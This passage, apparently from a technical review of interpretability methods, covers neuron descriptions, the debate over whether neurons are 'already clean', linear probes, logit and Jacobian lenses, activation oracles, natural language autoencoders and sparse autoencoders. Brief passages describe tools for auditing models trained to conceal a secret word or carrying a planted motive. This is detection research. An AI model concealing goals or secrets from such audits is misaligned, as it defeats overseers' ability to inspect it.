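| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy, all 10,000 passages | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Accuracy, half firing and half random | 100% | 75% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, all 10,000 passages | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P + R)$, so it is high only if both are. Accuracy over all passages is nearly useless for a neuron that seldom fires. If the neuron fires on 1% of passages, a description that never predicts firing is right 99% of the time. It is safer to report F1 or correlation over a natural sample of text, along with separate figures for missed and false activations.

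A unit's description also depends on which model writes it. Neuronpedia, a site that publishes such descriptions, shows several conflicting ones for one unit of a sparse autoencoder trained on the language model Qwen3-32B. One model described the unit as "the impact, the most, the risks", and another as common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Testing both descriptions on a sentence like "The dog is black" would help choose between them. Correct descriptions exist only for artificial functions, such as those in the FIND benchmark, so no score can compare a real unit's description with a correct one.

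If a neuron has several meanings, any single description will miss some of its activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, each with its own concept, and describes each group separately. This can work for neurons that seem impossible to explain with a single description. But enough groups could describe any neuron, or even a random direction, so the score has to include a penalty for the number of descriptions.

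### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata, one of the researchers who ran the 2023 study, now thinks its low percentage was misleading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the AI startup Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argues that most neurons can be understood directly and that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

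His main example is the neuron in Inception V1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had cited it for years as responding to a mixture of unrelated things. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata as finding over a hundred neurons in the same network that each respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

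The neuron's response to the pool table is better evidence than its response to cats and cars, because only the description "V shapes" predicts it. But HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This weaker claim leaves open how much of the response depends on the shape alone. Testing the neuron on drawings of bare V shapes, and on photographs of cats and cars that hide the V, would help distinguish the two claims. If the neuron barely responds to a bare V but responds strongly to a cat's face seen from the side, the description "V shapes" is too simple.

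Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit described in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. He attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting Inception V1 to its architecture. Almost none of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99–100% are after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones seemed to have neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

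This last observation is a good argument against superposition in that network, since a shortage of neurons should force unrelated features together. But the argument rests on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict activations in nine image networks, and found none easier to interpret than Inception V1, even though some were much newer. Running the same prediction task on Cammarata's modified network would show whether people who do not already know what he thinks each neuron means also find it easier to interpret.

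### Neurons that grow branches

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron starts to detect inputs related to those it already detects, and then inputs related to the new ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

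Under superposition, a network packs features together merely because they seldom occur at once, so a researcher who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. In his account, neurons grow branches, so the meanings are related and the researcher can look for the link, though it is sometimes well hidden. thezvi quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses. When decoded, those strings contained words with "pr".

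But a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. "Dog" leads to "lead", "lead" to "metal", and "metal" to "car", so a researcher could describe even an arbitrary mixture of dogs and cars as branches of one neuron. Following a neuron through training reduces this risk somewhat, because the links then have to match the order in which its responses appeared. Cammarata says that he followed the least legible neurons he could find while retraining the original Inception V1, and that they had spread to nearby, reasonable things. This explanation still needs a definition of "nearby" that other researchers could apply.

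### Four percentages that measure different things

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent language models compute

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

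where $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, $x$ is the input to the layer, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. A neuron that responds to dogs with positive values and to tax law with negative ones would count as two poles with one job each.

In a more direct comparison with the 2023 study, Hindustan Times reports Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have just one main meaning. The earlier study interpreted 1.7%. The sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way. But the criteria differ so much that the two figures don't measure improvement in the same thing, as thezvi also points out about the jump from 1.7% to 90%.

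The 2023 criterion required a machine-written description that let another model predict the neuron's activation on each token with a correlation above 0.7. The neuron in the worked example above has a single meaning, breeds of dog, but it would have failed because its description scored 0.62. The 2026 criterion requires a judgement that the neuron has one main job. A neuron can meet it even if no description predicts how strongly it fires on each token. The 70% therefore better reflects how many neurons have a recognisable theme, while the 1.7% better reflects how often GPT-4 described one accurately.

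| Figure | What it counts | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | All neurons of GPT-2 XL | A description whose predictions correlate above 0.7 with real activations |
| About 70% (2026) | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | One main meaning, by judgement |
| About 90% (2026) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| About 1% or less (2026) | Sampled cases in language models | The neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once |

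Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on the hats his supporters wear. Cammarata's tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations come just before the word "boat". He warns against treating the number as precise and says he kept it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

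### The replies, and what researchers have tested since

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries the descriptions may be incomplete, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal it. Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

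Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors, was harsher, calling the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's report (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His figure is compatible with the 90%, since one can name the main theme of most neurons without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

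A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), followed on 10 November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, instead of asking whether its top texts look alike. They grouped activations with the same computational function into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect, but they report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

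Using their descriptions, a judge model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, but the description "animals" did equally well in the example above. Their simulation test is more demanding. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then put back activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike the 2023 correlation, this result links the description to the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. It holds for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue account for most of the neurons' effect, since removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%.

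An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated that last measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token when the same 2.9% rise in loss was allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one token in a large model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every neuron has a good description. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in their model excludes an expert that is always on. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together would reduce the share needed to 12%. inneratom-ai did not test whether each neuron has a single meaning.

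Neurons seem simpler when judged by their outputs than by their inputs. An MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so it pushes the model's output in the same direction, or the reverse, whatever made it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The existing automated description, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this criterion the "John" neuron is simple, but someone reading its inputs might call it polysemantic, so the result does not confirm the 90% figure.

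The descriptions are already useful for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. This method generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A test that could settle the dispute

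None of these studies directly tests whether the inputs that activate the same neuron belong together. A person or model can find a common theme even in unrelated inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes, and the judgement that a neuron has one main function needs a similar control.

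A fair test would start with several hundred randomly chosen neuron poles from Qwen3-32B. Researchers would sample texts from each pole's whole activation range and sort them into groups. For a neuron with two groups, they would also make a false neuron by pairing one of its groups with a group from a different neuron in the same layer. Judges who did not know which pairs were real would write one description of each pair within a short, fixed word limit. A separate model would use the descriptions to predict activations on a new dataset full of near misses. Predictions for a false neuron would be scored against the activations of the two neurons that supplied its groups.

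If Cammarata is right, descriptions of real pairs should predict activations much better than descriptions of false pairs, because only the real pairs developed from a common origin. If both predict about equally well, the judges are supplying the theme themselves, and the 90% figure is weak evidence about the network. The word limit matters because a description like "cats or cars" would fit a false pair as easily as a real one. Neurons with a single group need to be compared with random directions that fire equally rarely. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim, and adding false pairs to it would take little extra work.

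Such a test would not answer Nanda's worry about combinations. For that, researchers would have to use the descriptions to predict what happens when two neurons fire together, then change both activations and check the prediction.

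## Reading information out of activations: probes, lenses and trained readers

A description of a neuron covers one component across many inputs. Researchers can also study the whole activation vector at one layer and one token to find out what information it holds about the input. A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors to detect a property chosen in advance, such as whether a passage is about a dog. Lenses and trained readers turn the vector into words, so researchers don't have to choose a property first.

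### Two recipes for a probe

To build a probe, researchers collect passages with and without dogs, run the model on each, and save the residual stream vector $h$ at a fixed layer and position. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn the vector into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad \min_{w,b}\; -\sum\left[y\log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\right] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

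Here $y$ is 1 for a dog passage and 0 for any other, and the last term keeps the weights small. A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. It subtracts the average vector of the other passages from that of the dog passages and puts the boundary halfway between them:

$$w = \mu_{\text{dog}} - \mu_{\text{other}}, \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,w \cdot (\mu_{\text{dog}} + \mu_{\text{other}})$$

These methods can find different directions. In the earlier example of an animal and a blank wall under varying light, logistic regression learns to subtract the wall's brightness, while the difference of means gives the wall a weight of zero and is less accurate. Logistic regression is better for measuring how much information a vector holds about a property, and the difference of means is better for showing how the vector changes with that property.

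The probe should read the vector at a token where the information has already appeared, because attention in these language models only uses the current and earlier tokens. In "The dog chased its", for example, the vector at "The" cannot contain information from "dog". To choose a layer, researchers should compare several on a validation set and then report the best one's accuracy on separate test data. All the tokens of a passage should go in the same set, since otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the passage.

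Testing a probe on its own training data is even worse, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate a few dozen vectors perfectly even if their labels are random. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested a probe this way. The probe was meant to detect answers influenced by a user's hint, and it reached an AUC of 0.77, which they warn is probably too high. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

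### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well even on fresh test data by memorising words. If a vector identifies the word "dog", a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the vector holds nothing about nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag from the 45 parts of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

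| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

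Random tags are an imperfect control. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag is the same in every sentence, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the control unusually easy for a probe that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This count increases with how hard the probe is to learn as well as with its mistakes.

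A good control for a probe preserves the shortcut that the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which vectors from a written chain of reasoning would rescue another run when copied into it. Vectors from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. All 50 real probes had higher AUCs than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

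### When the data change

A probe can pass these tests and still fail on text from other sources. Suppose one coordinate of the vector represents topic and another represents style. The dog passages come from chatty pet forums and have activations at (1, 3), while the other passages come from news reports and have activations at (−1, −3). The difference of means is (2, 6) and the boundary is at zero, so the probe classifies every passage correctly, including held-out passages from the same sources.

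A news report about a dog is at (1, −3) and scores 2 − 18 = −16, so the probe labels it "no dog". A forum post about cars scores +16, so the probe labels it "dog". If topic and style are unrelated in the new data, accuracy drops to 50%. Accuracy is also 50% on news reports alone if half are about dogs, but the AUC is 1 because dog reports score −16 and the others −20. A new threshold between those two scores fixes the probe for news reports, but no threshold separates dog texts from the rest when the data also includes forum posts.

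Random splits hide this failure, but holding out a whole source, such as every news report, reveals it if that source contains both kinds of passage. Reporting AUC alongside accuracy then shows whether the direction no longer separates the two kinds or only the threshold is wrong.

Even if a probe is accurate on every input, the model may not use the information the probe reads. The probe's own weights map the activation vector to the label, and the model may not compute any such mapping.

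### Lenses: borrowing the model's output layer

A language model already has a way to turn its last vector into words. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ holds the output vector for each token and norm is the final layer normalisation. The last vector is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, and the lens sets those additions to zero. The lens needs no labels or training, and in GPT-2 its predictions approach the model's final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

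In other models, the lens's readings from early layers are often wrong. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in two models the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favours some tokens, because it skips the later layers and their average contribution isn't zero. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits.

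Layers can also store the same information in different directions. Suppose the output layer reads the first coordinate as "car" and the second as "dog", and the later layers turn $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(0, h_1 + h_2)$. A middle vector of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), so the model outputs "dog", but the logit lens applied to the middle vector gives "car".

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and applies the model's output layer to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the layer's activation. Training adjusts only the correction, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues report much less bias and better predictions than the logit lens at every depth. They also found that corrections trained on one model worked nearly as well on a fine-tuned copy of it.

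The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, which is a drawback when looking for the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the model has to get from webs to a spider and then from a spider to 8. They found that on such prompts the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of the intermediate step.

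Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures effects instead of fitting predictions. A slight change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the table of slopes that links the two, and the lens averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \geq t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

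If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because moving the activation along the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely in the web prompt, but may make "web" or "bite" more likely in others. Averaging keeps the general tendency to say "spider", now or later. At intermediate layers of the web prompt, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

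Readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the basic lens can read out only concepts that fit in one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readouts to longer phrases. It tests them by swapping the activation while keeping the list of candidate phrases fixed, to see whether the ranking of those phrases changes with it.

### Checking a reading by changing it

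"Spider" might appear in the lens without contributing to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging it for "ant". They took the lens's directions for the two words, measured how much of each the vector contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector alone:

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ recovers the amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Making this swap at every token position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

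On 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the layers. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number, and is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some "6".

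The same method can read information that the model is not using for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. It must represent the language somewhere to continue in Spanish, but it does not depend on the copy that the lens reads.

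Much of a probe's direction can have little effect on the model's answer. In one experiment, researchers built difference-of-means probes for the unspoken intermediate step in 90 two-step prompts. They split each probe into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the amounts along the relevant J-lens directions fixed.

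### Models trained to describe activations

A lens gives a list of words, and one may want a sentence or an answer to a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, and after the second layer the software adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

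$$h' = h + \|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Training uses about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the target model was following, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and about 600,000 require identifying the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on facts that were not in the text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. On models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

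Activation oracles answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reduced invented and vague answers by using better training questions and activations from five layers instead of one. It also recommends sampling ten answers and keeping one only if at least eight samples agree on it. On the secret-word task, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Oracles given extra training on particular tasks never beat a simple linear probe, so a probe is the better choice for a yes-or-no property with labelled examples.

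Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation $h$ in a text $z$, and another, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the text alone. Both minimise the error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

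The researchers first train the verbaliser (AV) and the reconstructor (AR) on summaries of the text that led to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions, and the figure rises to 60–80%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor using this tool found a model's planted motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

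The error term does not require the text to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the score would be perfect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general objection that a text can be enough to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

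More training may not reduce invented claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) applied the same training method to three open models and found that they increased as reconstruction improved.

Editing a description can give some evidence that the information in it affects the model's output. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, an NLA described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched away from "rabbit", usually to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". But the same description also contained a false statement that the words "Wearing my white jacket" were in the prompt. A successful edit therefore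 supports only the claim that was edited.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests a single claim by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If nothing changes, the claim did not affect the score. If the reconstruction gets worse, the wording mattered, but the claim may still be false.

### Reading or guessing?

A trained reader is itself a capable language model, so it can answer correctly without finding anything in the activations beyond the nearby text. It may recover that text and infer the answer from it, or it may rely on what it already knows. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about political topics that Chinese models avoid, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

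*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) directly tests whether activation readers could be answering from recovered input text. A separate model reconstructs the input text from the activation, and an ordinary language model then answers from that reconstruction. This method matched an untrained reader on half of the tasks. On standard sets of questions about facts in the input, a model that saw only the original text did at least as well as the activation readers.

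A more revealing control keeps the tokens the same but varies the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version missing a necessary number. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both versions of a problem. The oracle received activations from the phrase alone and was asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

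That result is a strong reason not to trust the oracle's answers, but weaker evidence that the oracle extracted no information from the activations. Bauer and colleagues found that these oracles often output "No" whatever the question. On one task the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but the gap between its "Yes" and "No" logits gave an AUC of 0.83. Comparing that gap across the 54 pairs would be a fairer test.

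Even when the tokens are identical, a reader may still be recovering earlier text, because activations carry traces of earlier words. When Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning, every answer that the oracle updated correctly repeated a keyword from just before the phrase. A test should therefore use a fact that is absent from the text. For example, one could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same list of invented dog owners, with the breeds shuffled between the copies, and give both the prompt "My name is Maria Silva". Only the activations can then reveal whether Maria's dog is a terrier or a spaniel. A reader that ignores the activations gives the same answer for both copies, so it can be right at most half the time.

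## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Unlike a probe, it does not require a property chosen in advance or labelled examples of that property. Researchers developed SAEs for language models to undo superposition. A layer that stores three features in two dimensions shows why this can work and where errors come from.

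### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "dog", "car" and "tax law" as directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two different directions is −½. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the layer's activation vector is $f_1$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the exact strengths of the three features.

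If "dog" and "car" are both active, the layer holds $f_1 + f_2 = -f_3$, the opposite of "tax law". The dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both features appear at half their true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the layer holds zero, the same as when none are active.

Better weights can't fix this error, because a reader of the form $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$ would need $w = 0$ to give "dog" a value of 1 whether it was alone, with "car" or with "tax law", and it would then give 1 for every input. How much the error matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 30%, the share is a third.

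### How an SAE learns its directions

In a real network the directions are unknown, so an SAE has to learn them from activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each entry $z_j$ is a latent, and $d_j$ is its direction in the original activation space. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the latents:

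$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild every vector perfectly with two latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, but this would reveal nothing new. The penalty favours directions that rebuild typical vectors with little total activation. The decoder directions must keep a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

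The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If one latent exactly matches the direction of a feature of strength $a$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 produces an activation of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.08 produces no activation.

Two newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE leaves a latent unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest latents across a batch of vectors, so some vectors can use more latents than others.

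In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. That is 32 latents for each of the stream's 2,304 dimensions. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU. In their main comparison, about 160 latents, or 0.2% of the total, were active per token.

Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but makes each vector harder to read. Researchers usually report the average number of active latents, L0, together with the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector:

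$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, increasing $K$ from 20 to 100 raised a TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.90 to 0.95, but we can't tell from these scores which setting gives the right features.

### When sparsity rewards the wrong dictionary

Penalising total activation can lead an SAE to learn a "dog" latent that fires on every dog except terriers. Suppose "dog" and "terrier" are perpendicular directions $d$ and $t$ of length 1. Every terrier is a dog, so a text about a terrier produces $d + t$. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both to be active, with a total activation of 2. A single latent along $d + t$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours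 using this latent for terriers and the "dog" latent only for other dogs.

Researchers call this feature absorption. It is hard to spot by reading the texts that activate the "dog" latent, because they are all about dogs. But someone using the latent to detect dogs would miss all the texts about terriers.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed absorption among the main flaws of SAEs, but thought that Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on it. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own latents. If the smallest dictionary has room for "dog" but not for "terrier", its "dog" latent has to fire on terriers as well.

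### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how a layer computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse latents and decoder, but it learns to predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). For example, it can predict what an MLP adds to the residual stream from the MLP's input. Each latent then links a condition in the input ("the text mentions a dog") to an effect on the output, and researchers can chain these links across layers into attribution graphs. A transcoder can also go wrong by predicting an MLP's output accurately but computing it differently than the MLP does.

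### Recovering features that are already known

To test whether SAEs find the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The best match among 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

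Features of real text vary widely in frequency, so the researchers also used a long-tailed setting, in which the most common features were active on 1 in 16 vectors and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

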